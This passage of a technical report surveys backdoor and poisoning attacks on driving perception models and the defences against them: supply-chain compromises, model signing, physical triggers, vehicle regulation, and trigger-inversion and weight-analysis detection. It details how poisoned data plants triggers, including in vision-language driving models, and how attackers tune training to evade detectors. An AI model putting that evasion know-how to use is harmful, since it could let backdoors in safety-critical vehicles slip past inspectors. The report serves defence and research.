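Ray is an open-source program that divides large training jobs among clusters of computers. Its job interface accepts commands without a password, so anyone who can reach a Ray server over the network can run code on it. Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a flaw because they intend the program only for strictly controlled networks, but many users have left their servers open to the internet.

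MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks, places the first known campaign between September 2023 and March 2024. The attackers hit education, cryptocurrency and biopharma organisations, among others. Oligo Security, which uncovered the campaign, found that intruders had controlled some machines for at least seven months.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, Oligo, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. In November 2025, they submitted jobs through the same open interface and then used Ray's scheduler to spread to every computer in a cluster. They installed cryptocurrency miners and tools for stealing data. To avoid notice, they limited their processor use to about 60% and hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's monitoring.

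Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes decoys set up to attract attackers, and they confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised.

Attackers exploited a different Ray flaw in 2026. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI* reports that CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August. Federal agencies had until 20 August to fix the software or stop using it.

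SC Media quotes a warning from Oligo's researchers that intruders on a Ray cluster could alter models or infect them during training. The documented attackers took computing power and data instead. But seven months is long enough for many training runs, and removing the cryptocurrency miner afterwards would not undo any changes to the weights.

Commercial AI services can also fail to keep customers out of each other's files and models. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security firm Wiz got into services run by SAP and Hugging Face. The Wiz researchers reached customers' private files at SAP and other users' public and private models at Hugging Face. Reese and colleagues warn that such weaknesses could let an attacker modify the models.

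### Sabotage by an insider

An employee may already have the access needed to tamper with training. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for interfering with model training (Rogelberg, 2024). The company alleges that he tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). It sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024).

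According to an earlier TechNode (2024) article based on a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face to insert destructive code into models that the team shared, which made training unstable and the results worse than expected. ByteDance has not confirmed this account. It called online claims of 8,000 affected graphics processors and losses in the tens of millions "seriously exaggerated", and said that its commercial projects and large models had not been harmed.

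If the allegations are true, the sabotage made training visibly worse; a backdoor would have been harder to notice. Reese and colleagues suggest limiting each employee's access and running work on short-lived machines that return to a clean state after use. Resetting a machine removes hostile programs left on it but does not repair tampered weights already copied elsewhere.

### Whether anyone has confirmed a learned backdoor

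No one has publicly confirmed a learned backdoor in a deployed image classifier. The incidents described here that came after the January 2026 report by Reese and colleagues involved stolen data, stolen computing power or software flaws, with no sign of a planted trigger. But they show that attackers have gained the access needed to plant one.

### Following a signed model to the vehicle developer

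Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that repositories require digital signatures for models. An attacker who can edit a web page can replace a hash posted there with one that matches a tampered file, but forging a signature requires the signer's private key.

Suppose a trainer has finished a road-sign classifier for a vehicle developer. On the training server, a signing program computes the hash of every file in the delivery, including the weights, the description of the architecture and the settings. It writes the hashes into a list, called a manifest, and signs the list:

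signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

The trainer then uploads the files, the manifest and the signature to a storage service. The developer downloads them, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. It also runs

Verify(public key, manifest, signature)

The developer needs to get the trainer's public key through a separate channel, for example with the contract. Otherwise, an intruder on the storage service could replace both the key and the model. If both checks succeed, the developer knows that someone with the trainer's private key signed this manifest and that no listed file has changed since.

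| Event | Result of the developer's check |
|---|---|
| A data seller poisons the training images | Passes |
| The trainer plants a backdoor during training | Passes |
| An intruder edits the weights before the program signs them | Passes |
| Someone replaces the weights in storage or during the download | Fails |
| Someone steals the private key and signs a changed model | Passes until the developer stops trusting the key |
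| Someone substitutes an older model that the trainer also signed | Passes unless the developer checks the version |
| Another supplier compresses the weights for the car's computer | Fails, even if the change is harmless |

A valid signature shows where the model came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. A malicious trainer has a reason to sign a backdoored model, because the developer expects a signature. The signature may still help in a dispute, because the trainer cannot easily deny having delivered that file.

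Compression makes it harder to verify model files for vehicles. A network trained on large servers often has to be made smaller or given less precise weights before it can run on a car's computer. This changes the file's hash, so whoever converts the model has to sign the new file. The developer then has to trust that party as well, or do its own conversion of the signed original and compare the results.

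The developer must also check who signed the files. The account behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its files with its own key, and a program that checked only whether the signature was valid would have accepted them. Some signing systems, such as Sigstore, record signatures in a public log, so a trainer that watches the log can spot signatures made with a stolen key.

### Signed build records

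A build record identifies the source code and automated process that produced a file. The service that ran the process signs the record. PyPI calls these records attestations, but they come from a build service, not from a processor that reports which code it is running.

In the Ultralytics attack, versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no build records and no matching activity in the source code, which showed that they had been uploaded directly. The two earlier malicious releases had records that correctly identified the project's own build process. PyPI says this narrowed the investigation, because the malicious code had to come from either the source code or the build. But a client that accepted every package with a valid record would have installed the miner from these releases.

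A trainer could provide a similar record for a model, listing the training code, the settings, and hashes of the datasets and final weights. The client could then reject weights that did not come from any recorded run. But a trainer that also controls the service that writes the record can falsify it. Some processors can sign a statement about the code they are running, which reduces the need to trust the trainer. Even an accurate record would not reveal whether the listed datasets were poisoned.

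### Bills of materials for models

A bill of materials for a model lists its components, including the datasets, any pretrained network it started from, and the libraries used in training, with their versions and hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, also have fields for models and datasets.

The list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. When PyPI removed the infected Ultralytics releases, a vehicle developer with complete lists could have searched them for the four version numbers and found every model that needed retraining. Without the lists, it would have had to ask each supplier, which might not have recorded the version. The same search would work if researchers found a backdoor in a popular pretrained network.

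A bill of materials is only as reliable as the party that writes it. A malicious trainer can leave out a poisoned dataset, and an honest one may not know that a component is unsafe. A signature on the list identifies who issued it but does not verify its contents.

### Adoption in practice

Projects do not always use these measures fully. Ultralytics had already adopted PyPI's safer publishing method, which replaces permanent access tokens with short-lived ones. But it had not cancelled an old token, which the attacker used. In response, PyPI planned to look for tokens that projects no longer need.

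The checks on the user's side were also incomplete. In December 2024, installation tools did not yet compare build records with a package's expected origin, and an ordinary installation would not necessarily stop when a record was missing. PyPI expected the records to stop more attacks once tools began making that comparison. Until then, investigators could use the records after an attack.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns failures of more basic protections. The number of exposed Ray servers grew sharply even though the maintainers had published security instructions after the first campaign. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI model from an account that did not belong to OpenAI could still top a major repository's trending list. A vehicle developer therefore cannot assume that a repository has checked who published a model, and should specify the expected signer, file formats and component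 list in its contracts.

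## Effects on a vehicle and what vehicle approval checks

A sign classifier's output passes through several other programs before it affects steering or braking, and some of those programs have information that could expose a mistake. The danger of a backdoor therefore depends partly on the rest of the driving system.

### From the camera to the brakes

In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, Khan, Islam and Hasan divide a conventional driving system into three stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, planning predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage depends on correct results from the one before it, so an error in perception can affect how the car brakes.

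Suppose a car whose detector has the BadNets backdoor approaches a stop sign with a yellow square on it. The detector outputs a box, a category and a confidence score for each object in a camera frame. Here the box is in the right place, but the category is "speed limit". The score may not reveal the mistake, since a backdoored model can give a wrong category a very high score.

A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames. If it requires the same detection in several frames, it can discard a mistake that appears in only one. But a sticker stays on the sign and can cause the same mistake in frame after frame. Some trackers accept an object after a single observation. The one in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) did this, and dropped the object only after one second without another observation.

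Many cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the system compares the results. It treats a camera box b_C and a lidar box b_L as the same object if

IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

Proj projects the lidar box onto the camera image. IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold.

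The misread sign passes this comparison because the backdoor changed the sign's category but not its bounding box. Lidar can confirm that a flat object stands by the road, but it is poorly suited to reading what is printed on it. It is more useful against a backdoor that makes a pedestrian disappear from the camera's results, because it can still detect something solid in the road. Early fusion offers less protection because one network combines the raw data from all the sensors, so there is no separate lidar result to compare with the camera's.

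A detailed map may record a stop sign at the junction. If the planner gives the map priority over the camera, the car stops. But maps can be out of date or leave out temporary signs, so a developer cannot always give them priority.

| Stage | Mistakes it may correct | Mistakes that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A wrong category in one frame | The same wrong category in every frame |
| Late fusion | A missing car or pedestrian | A misread sign |
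| Map | A misread permanent sign | A misread temporary or new sign |
| Planning | An implausible speed limit for the road | A plausible but wrong limit |
| Control | Small departures from the planned path | A wrong path |

Even small perception errors can affect how a vehicle drives. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a search for detection errors that would mislead a planner trained to imitate human driving. The errors resembled those of a real detector in size and kind, yet some made the planner accelerate without cause. A check that rejects only obviously implausible detections would probably miss them.

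### Camera-only and end-to-end systems

Cameras cost less than lidar and radar, and many developers prefer them. A car with only cameras has no independent sensor to detect a pedestrian that the image-recognition model misses. Leaving out lidar and radar matters much less for misread signs, because those sensors cannot read signs well.

An end-to-end system replaces most of the separate stages with one network. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The network receives camera images, the car's speed and its route, and outputs waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next moments. A simple controller then converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration.

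This design has no intermediate "speed limit" label that developers could check against a map or rule. They can still check the waypoints, for example by running a separate radar-based emergency-braking system. That system might prevent a collision with a car ahead, but it would not detect that the car should have stopped at an empty junction.

Sun and colleagues also show that an attacker can mislead an end-to-end system for a whole journey. They put changing patterns on a display at the back of a leading car, and the car behind followed the attacker's route in 34 of 39 simulated cases. They also tested the attack on a small physical robot car. The system replanned repeatedly but did not correct the error. This was not a backdoor attack, because the patterns exploited a network that had not been tampered with.

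A backdoor can also enter through a part of the system that doesn't choose actions. *BadDreamer* (2026) covers driving systems that use a world model, a network that predicts what the road will look like next. The attacker poisons some of the video used to adapt the world model, so that it predicts a clear road when the trigger is present. The driving module receives this false prediction and plans no evasive movement, even though its training labels were clean.

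Inspecting camera frames one at a time can miss a trigger that unfolds over time. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a particular pattern of movement by several nearby vehicles, and each frame looks like ordinary traffic. Training on similar but harmless movements teaches the network to respond only to the exact pattern.

### Cars that remember road signs

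The best evidence on how commercial cars handle false sign readings comes from attacks without backdoors. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from popular brands, from model years 2023 or 2024. They put printed patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide the signs from the cars' cameras. They designed the patches using publicly available models, without access to the cars' software.

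The cars drove towards the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public model, three times each. Only two combinations worked, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, and they succeeded in all three trials. The original studies of these attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when transferring patches between models.

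One likely reason is that the cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four still responded as though the sign were there. These three cleared the sign from memory when they passed its position, however long that took.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it only has to succeed once. If the car has n separate chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds with probability s each time, then

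chance of hiding the sign = sⁿ

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.5 and n = 10, the attacker has about a 0.1% chance of hiding the sign and a 99.9% chance of creating a false one. Raising s to 0.94 gives a 54% chance of hiding it. The formulas assume that the chances are independent, but successive frames of the same sign are not independent. A trigger that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so these figures may understate the chance of hiding a sign.

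An attack that turns a stop sign into a speed-limit sign has to make the car both miss the stop sign and detect a speed-limit sign. If the car recognizes the stop sign even once, it may store that result, and the outcome then depends on how the system handles two conflicting signs in one place. Attack success rates for single images therefore do not show how often a car would run the stop sign.

Wang and colleagues' patches had to work on unfamiliar models, whereas a malicious trainer builds the trigger into the model that the car will use. The low success rate in these tests is therefore weak evidence that cars are protected against backdoors, although the cars' memory would affect both kinds of attack.

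### Lane detection and traffic cones

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran backdoored lane detectors on moving vehicles. A lane detector outputs the positions of lane boundaries rather than categories, so the backdoor made it draw those boundaries in the wrong direction. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones in the neighbouring lane, one upright and one on its side.

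Han and colleagues assumed an attacker who could change the training data but did not control the training or know which type of model the client would use. In the first version, the attacker added the cones to 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images and drew false lane boundaries on those images. They tested four types of lane detector on 50 ordinary images and the same 50 with cones added, and measured the angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel.

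| Lane detector | Honest model, with cones | Backdoored model, without cones | Backdoored model, with cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 24.0° |

The figures for the backdoored models are averages over different amounts of poisoned data. Even 20 poisoned images caused errors of 16° to 25°. A car that drove ten metres 24° off course would end up about four metres to one side, more than the width of a typical lane.

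The second version hid the poisoned content from anyone checking the full-size images. Training software usually shrinks images first, and an attacker can alter a picture so that it becomes a different one when shrunk. A reviewer would see a right-hand bend with correct lane boundaries, while the network received a left-hand bend with cones and the boundaries for the right-hand bend. The errors were between 21° and 35°. A client could look for such images by inspecting the resized versions.

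Han and colleagues then tested real cones with a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development car, in a parking area and on an ordinary road. In one run, the ground vehicle identified a right turn as a left turn, steered left and hit roadside trees. They showed successful attacks with the cones at several distances, but only in pictures and videos. These demonstrations show that a backdoor can make a vehicle leave its lane, but they don't measure how often the attack succeeds at different distances, speeds or light levels.

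Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* that earlier lane backdoors had limited effect when the viewpoint, weather or light changed. They used irregular patches resembling mud on the road or the lens, and trained the model to respond to many shapes. Across digital and physical tests, their success rate averaged about 25 percentage points higher than that of the older methods.

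### Road signs at different distances

A trigger pasted onto an image may not work when it is physically placed on a sign. *BadDet+* (2026) cites experiments by Doan and colleagues in which backdoors trained with artificial triggers worked poorly on physical objects such as traffic signs. The same group later made physical attacks work. Videos on the website for *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) show detectors misclassifying a give-way sign and an 80 km/h sign as 110 km/h signs when the trigger is present.

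In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a trigger that an attacker can switch on from a distance. They drew a shape on road signs in ink that glows only under ultraviolet light. The attacker in their study controls the training and uploads the finished model to a public repository. The backdoored models failed to detect a marked sign, detected a sign on a blank board, or classified another sign as a stop sign.

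The main test used 104 phone photographs of physical signs, 60 centimetres across, taken from five metres away. Attack success rates ranged from 94% to 100% for two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Average precision, the usual accuracy measure for detectors, fell by only 0.14% on clean images. The light level was 1,000 lux, far lower than the 25,000 to 30,000 lux in which Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars.

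The success rate dropped markedly when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the sign's small size in the picture and argue that the drop does not matter, because cars act on signs only when they are close. The argument is stronger for a false stop sign than for a hidden one. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 20 metres in 1.4 seconds. If it had already detected the real sign from farther away, a memory like the one Wang and colleagues found could defeat the hiding attack. The experiment used no vehicle, so it does not show whether this would happen.

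### Objects and people

Other triggers are ordinary objects. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) uses about 11,800 real images and video frames in which a T-shirt or hat makes the detector miss a person. *Phantom* uses the way objects interact as the trigger, by interfering with the step in which a detector removes duplicate boxes.

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed results on distance, angle and light. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker was a labelling contractor who changed labels in 1,779 of 118,287 training images but did not alter the images themselves. One version of the backdoor made the detector classify the person as a stop sign, and another made it fail to detect the person.

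Zhao and colleagues filmed real people with a fixed phone camera. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack worked on YOLO-V8, the newer of the two detectors they tested. An angle of 0° means the person faced the camera.

| Light | Distance | Angle | Person called a stop sign | Person missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 1–11 m | −90° to 90° | 100% | 100% |
| Corridor, lit from behind | 4–12 m | 0° | 100% | 100% |
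| Strong sun | 3–9 m | −45° to 90° | 99.9% | 100% |
| Shade and strong sun | 4–8 m | 0° | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor | 5.5 m | −180° to 180° | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Indoor | 1–17 m | 0° | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Changes in light or viewpoint affect the relative positions of the person and umbrella less than they affect a sticker's colours, which probably explains why the attack was so reliable. But each row comes from a single video, so its hundreds of frames are not independent tests. The longest distance was 17 metres and the camera never moved, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a car approaching at speed.

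The umbrella trigger was also imprecise. When the person and umbrella were in other positions, the newer detector still mistook the person for a stop sign in 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% in the worst video. A test team could notice the backdoor from these false alarms.

### Attacks on combined sensors

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, most of which targeted one type of sensor. They found few attacks on the combination of sensors and little real-world testing. They also warned that attackers can target the rules a system uses to reconcile conflicting sensor readings.

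In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in lidar detectors and in models that combine lidar with a camera. They assume an attacker who can poison a small part of a public dataset and knows the wavelength of the lidar's laser, but not the model's design. The physical trigger is a coated surface that reflects the laser strongly from many angles. The model may miss a car carrying this surface or detect it as smaller than it is.

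They report a success rate of 93.5% on lidar and camera data recorded outdoors, more than 41 percentage points above earlier physical attacks. To make the trigger less sensitive to angle and distance, they simulated the coating's reflections across a range of both when preparing the poisoned data. The attack also worked on the combined models. A second sensor therefore helps most when it has a separate detector trained on separate data, so that one poisoned dataset cannot compromise both detectors.

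### Vision-language driving models

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models to describe a scene or choose an action. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), a red balloon made a model recommend sudden acceleration 92% of the time. The tests used the researchers' own images and nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings.

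*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attack whose trigger combines graffiti in the image with a change of language in the text. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against DriveVLM-Large, and no input without the trigger set it off. Both figures measure the model's answers, so they don't establish how a complete car would respond if its other systems' outputs conflicted with the model's.

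### Why more test driving may not help

A test drive checks more than a validation set does because it includes tracking, planning and braking, but it can reveal a backdoor only if the vehicle encounters the trigger. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres, passes one stop sign per kilometre, and one sign in 10 million carries the attacker's mark. The fleet would have less than a 10% chance of passing a marked sign, according to the sampling formula used for validation images. If only the attacker uses the mark, it would not appear during the test drives at all.

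Counting camera frames can overstate how much such a test covers. A car may photograph the same sign a hundred times as it approaches, but if the sign has no trigger, none of those pictures will show one. The number of different signs is a better measure, and the number of different kinds of marks on them is better still.

Developers also use scenario catalogues, collections of situations to reproduce on a track or in a simulator. A catalogue can include rare dangers that a road test would meet only by chance, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, but developers still have to think of each situation. Han and colleagues did not find their arrangement of cones in any of the common driving datasets they searched, so a catalogue built from such data would omit it.

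Randomly varying a test scenario can reveal some failures but can miss those an attacker could cause deliberately. *Attacking Motion Planners* adjusted a driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of perception errors in each scenario, then searched deliberately for harmful errors and found some in a variety of urban and motorway scenarios. Passing 100 random tests shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate under the same random conditions is below about 3%. It gives no upper bound on how often the system fails when an attacker chooses the error.

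Simulation also shows only how a car behaves with the materials, light and camera that the simulator reproduces. If a physical trigger depends on fluorescent ink or unusual laser reflections that the simulator leaves out, the backdoor may stay inactive even when the scenario includes the right object.

Road tests are more likely to catch triggers made of everyday objects. A fleet that drove in the rain, for example, would pass many people with umbrellas. The balloon backdoor had a false attack rate of 0.3%. If that rate held on ordinary roads and the model made one decision per second, it would command sudden acceleration about 11 times an hour with no balloon present, which a test driver would notice.

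### UN Regulation 155 and supplier duties

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority has to approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, adds cybersecurity to this approval. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

The manufacturer must first show that it has a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life. These processes must cover the manufacturer's dependence on contracted suppliers and service providers. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then identify and manage risks from suppliers, assess the vehicle's critical parts and document the protective measures. These duties cover risks from a firm that trains a sign detector under contract.

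Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to carry out "appropriate and sufficient" testing of its security measures before approval, and the authority or its technical service checks a sample of those measures on a vehicle. However, the Regulation contains no specific test for backdoors in neural networks. If the manufacturer's risk assessment treats the trainer as trustworthy, there may be no relevant security measure to test. An authority could object to that assessment, but only if it recognised the gap.

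ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, describes how to do much of this work. The customer evaluates a supplier's ability to meet cybersecurity requirements and includes those requirements in its request for a quotation. The two then agree in writing who is responsible for which activities. A customer could use this agreement to demand the training records, the random numbers and the right to repeat parts of the training, but the standard does not require these terms.

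### Safety standards for AI and driving functions

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, the selection and checking of datasets, testing, and monitoring after release. Under it, developers also assemble an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

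These requirements could expose careless data collection or poor labels, and records of where each dataset came from would help an investigator. The requirements are less suited to finding deliberate poisoning. The checkerboard attack needed only 20 poisoned images out of 50,000, all correctly labelled, so the dataset could still have met a requirement for 99.9% correct labels.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken but a function is not good enough, as when a camera system misses pedestrians in low sun. Developers who follow it try to find unknown dangerous scenarios and reduce the remaining risk. It does not cover cybersecurity threats.

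This division is hard to apply to backdoors. ISO 21448 covers a network that learned by accident to misread signs with yellow marks, but the same behaviour is a cybersecurity problem if a trainer planted it. Engineers who discover the error may not know which it is, so the two teams need to share such findings to avoid each leaving the case to the other.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to naming backdoors than the vehicle rules do. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The article does not specify a test or a maximum attack success rate.

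Article 15 affects type-approved cars only indirectly. Article 2(2) of the Act excludes products covered by certain older EU laws, including the main regulations on vehicle approval and safety, from most of its requirements. Instead, the Act amended the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules for AI safety components. Article 15 is therefore not a current approval test, so carmakers and buyers cannot assume that an approved car has been tested against it.

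### The US rule on connected vehicles

The United States has no equivalent type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a separate rule that restricts software and hardware from suppliers with specified links to China or Russia.

For passenger vehicles, the software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and cover external communications and automated driving. They exclude ordinary driver assistance, because automated driving here means a system that can perform the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. The hardware restrictions cover communications equipment and generally begin with model year 2030. Companies have to declare that they comply and keep supporting records.

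Compliance with the rule depends on who supplied the software, not on how the model behaves, so a backdoored driving model from a permitted supplier could comply. Checking a supplier's ownership may keep out some attackers, but it does not address a dishonest employee or an intruder at a permitted company.

### Required processes and required tests

The table separates what each text requires or recommends from the testing it involves. The ISO documents are voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes them binding.

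| Text | Process or document | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Risk management that includes suppliers | Tests of the security measures the manufacturer has chosen |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Supplier evaluation and written division of duties | Tests based on the identified security risks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data requirements and a documented safety argument | Tests against the AI system's safety requirements |
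| ISO 21448 | Analysis of hazardous scenarios | Known scenarios and a search for unknown ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | No direct requirement for type-approved cars |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Declarations about suppliers | None of the model's behaviour |

Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team of attackers or a certification body test AI models before organisations use them in critical systems. A manufacturer could include such a test in its work for Regulation 155, and an authority could ask to see the results. But none of these texts specifically requires a backdoor test, so a client that wants one has to require it in the contract with the trainer or run it itself. A bill of materials can show the tester which datasets and pretrained networks to examine, but it cannot replace the test.

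## Inspecting a delivered model for hidden triggers

A client that has only the finished weights and a few clean images can still look for a backdoor in two main ways without guessing the trigger. In trigger inversion, the client works backwards from a wrong answer to the image change that would cause it. In weight analysis, the client looks for statistical traces in the weights without running the model on any image. The undetectability proofs show that no method can find every backdoor, but both approaches have found many that an accuracy test would miss.

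### Searching backwards for the trigger

The best-known form of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse, introduced in 2019. Jia and colleagues explain that it assumes attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice. Getting a clean model to label pictures of every other sign "speed limit" would require changing a large part of each picture, but with a backdoored model, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

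The client picks a category t and searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel to replace, and the pattern supplies the new colours. An image x then becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

sum over the clean images of loss(f(x′), t) + λ·‖m‖₁

Here f is the delivered model and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the values in the mask, which is roughly the number of replaced pixels. The loss is small when the model classifies the changed images as t. The other term penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two.

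The client runs this search by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the mask and pattern. At each step, the gradient shows which pixel changes would bring the answer closer to t, so the client does not have to try the 10³⁰ possible small patches one by one.

### Deciding which patch is too small

The client repeats the search for every category and compares the patch sizes. The table uses invented sizes for a classifier with seven categories.

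| Category | Smallest patch, in pixels | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 92 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Give way | 104 | 7 | 0.7 |
| No entry | 88 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Speed limit | 21 | 76 | 7.3 |
| Warning | 110 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Parking | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 101 | 4 | 0.4 |

The median size is 97 pixels. The median of the distances in the third column, called the median absolute deviation, is 7. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 10.4, which estimates the standard deviation of the sizes, assuming they are normally distributed apart from any outliers. Each category's anomaly index is its distance divided by 10.4. Neural Cleanse flags a category if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The threshold is 2 because about 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Here Neural Cleanse flags "speed limit" and gives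 the client a picture of the suspected trigger.

An ordinary standard deviation would work less well, because the outliers inflate it. If "roundabout" also had a small patch of 25 pixels, the 21-pixel patch would be only 1.5 ordinary standard deviations below the mean. Using the median absolute deviation would still flag both categories.

The test is unreliable when a model has few categories, and the US road-sign models of Gu and colleagues had only three. If a three-category model with no hidden trigger had patches of 80, 95 and 98 pixels, the smallest would have an index of 3.4 and raise a false alarm.

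### Triggers that the basic search misses

For each category, Neural Cleanse searches for one patch that makes the model assign images of all kinds to that category. An attacker can instead train the model to misread only stop signs as speed-limit signs when the patch is present, and to ignore the patch on every other sign. The client then has to search each pair of source and target categories separately. For the 43 categories of the German traffic-sign collection, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

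K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, saves time by running every search for a few steps and then mostly continuing those whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. It still picks other categories at random now and then, in case the search for a real trigger starts slowly. In their final report on TrojAI, IARPA's detection programme, Reese and colleagues say that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse.

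The search can also return scattered pixels that change the model's answer but look nothing like the real trigger. TABOR, a method related to Neural Cleanse, penalises patches that are large or scattered, or that cover important parts of the picture. TopoTrigger favours patches made of few separate pieces and runs several times to collect different candidates. These preferences help if the attacker used a compact sticker, but could lead to the wrong pattern if the attacker used something else.

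Some triggers change the whole picture, so there is no small patch to find. WaNet, for example, warps the picture slightly. FeatureRE searches for triggers in the network's internal values as well as in the pixels. Its developers found that triggered images share a distinctive pattern in those values even when the visible change differs from picture to picture. In tests that included WaNet and BadNets attacks, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly.

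### Changing the training to defeat the search

A trainer can also reduce the difference that Neural Cleanse measures. In the example above, if the smallest patch for "speed limit" were 80 pixels instead of 21, its index would be 1.6 and the model would pass.

Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can easily evade detection. They planted BadNets backdoors in models trained on CIFAR-10 and changed the training settings for the triggered images, using ten models for each setting. The anomaly index fell as the changes became larger, and in one case half of the backdoored models escaped detection. The changes also weakened the backdoor, so the attacker may have to accept a lower success rate.

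Other attacks interfere with the gradient. A team at Indiana University found that trigger inversion works partly because a backdoored model's output changes slowly around images with the trigger, which gives the search a broad target. The team then built GRASP, an attack that narrows that target. It evaded gradient-based searches, and the backdoor still worked.

### Looking for traces in the weights

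Weight analysis uses a model's weights to predict whether it has a backdoor. Usually, an inspector collects many models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, and computes the same measurements for each, including the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, the spread of the weights, and the singular values of each weight matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The inspector then trains a second, much simpler classifier to separate clean from backdoored models using these measurements. The client computes the same measurements for the delivered model, and the classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the model has a backdoor.

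One variant needs no collection of models. The last layer of a network gives each category a score by multiplying the incoming values by that category's weights and adding up the results. In most common designs, those incoming values are never negative. A trigger that must override every kind of image therefore tends to need large positive weights for the attacker's category. A team at the University of California San Diego adds up the weights for each category and applies Dixon's Q test, which calculates

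Q = (gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour) / (range of all the values)

Suppose the sums for five categories are 3.9, 4.1, 4.3, 4.4 and 7.2. Then Q = 2.8/3.3, or about 0.85, which is above the usual limit of 0.71 for five values, so the last category is suspicious. Like Neural Cleanse, this test is designed for triggers that work on all kinds of images.

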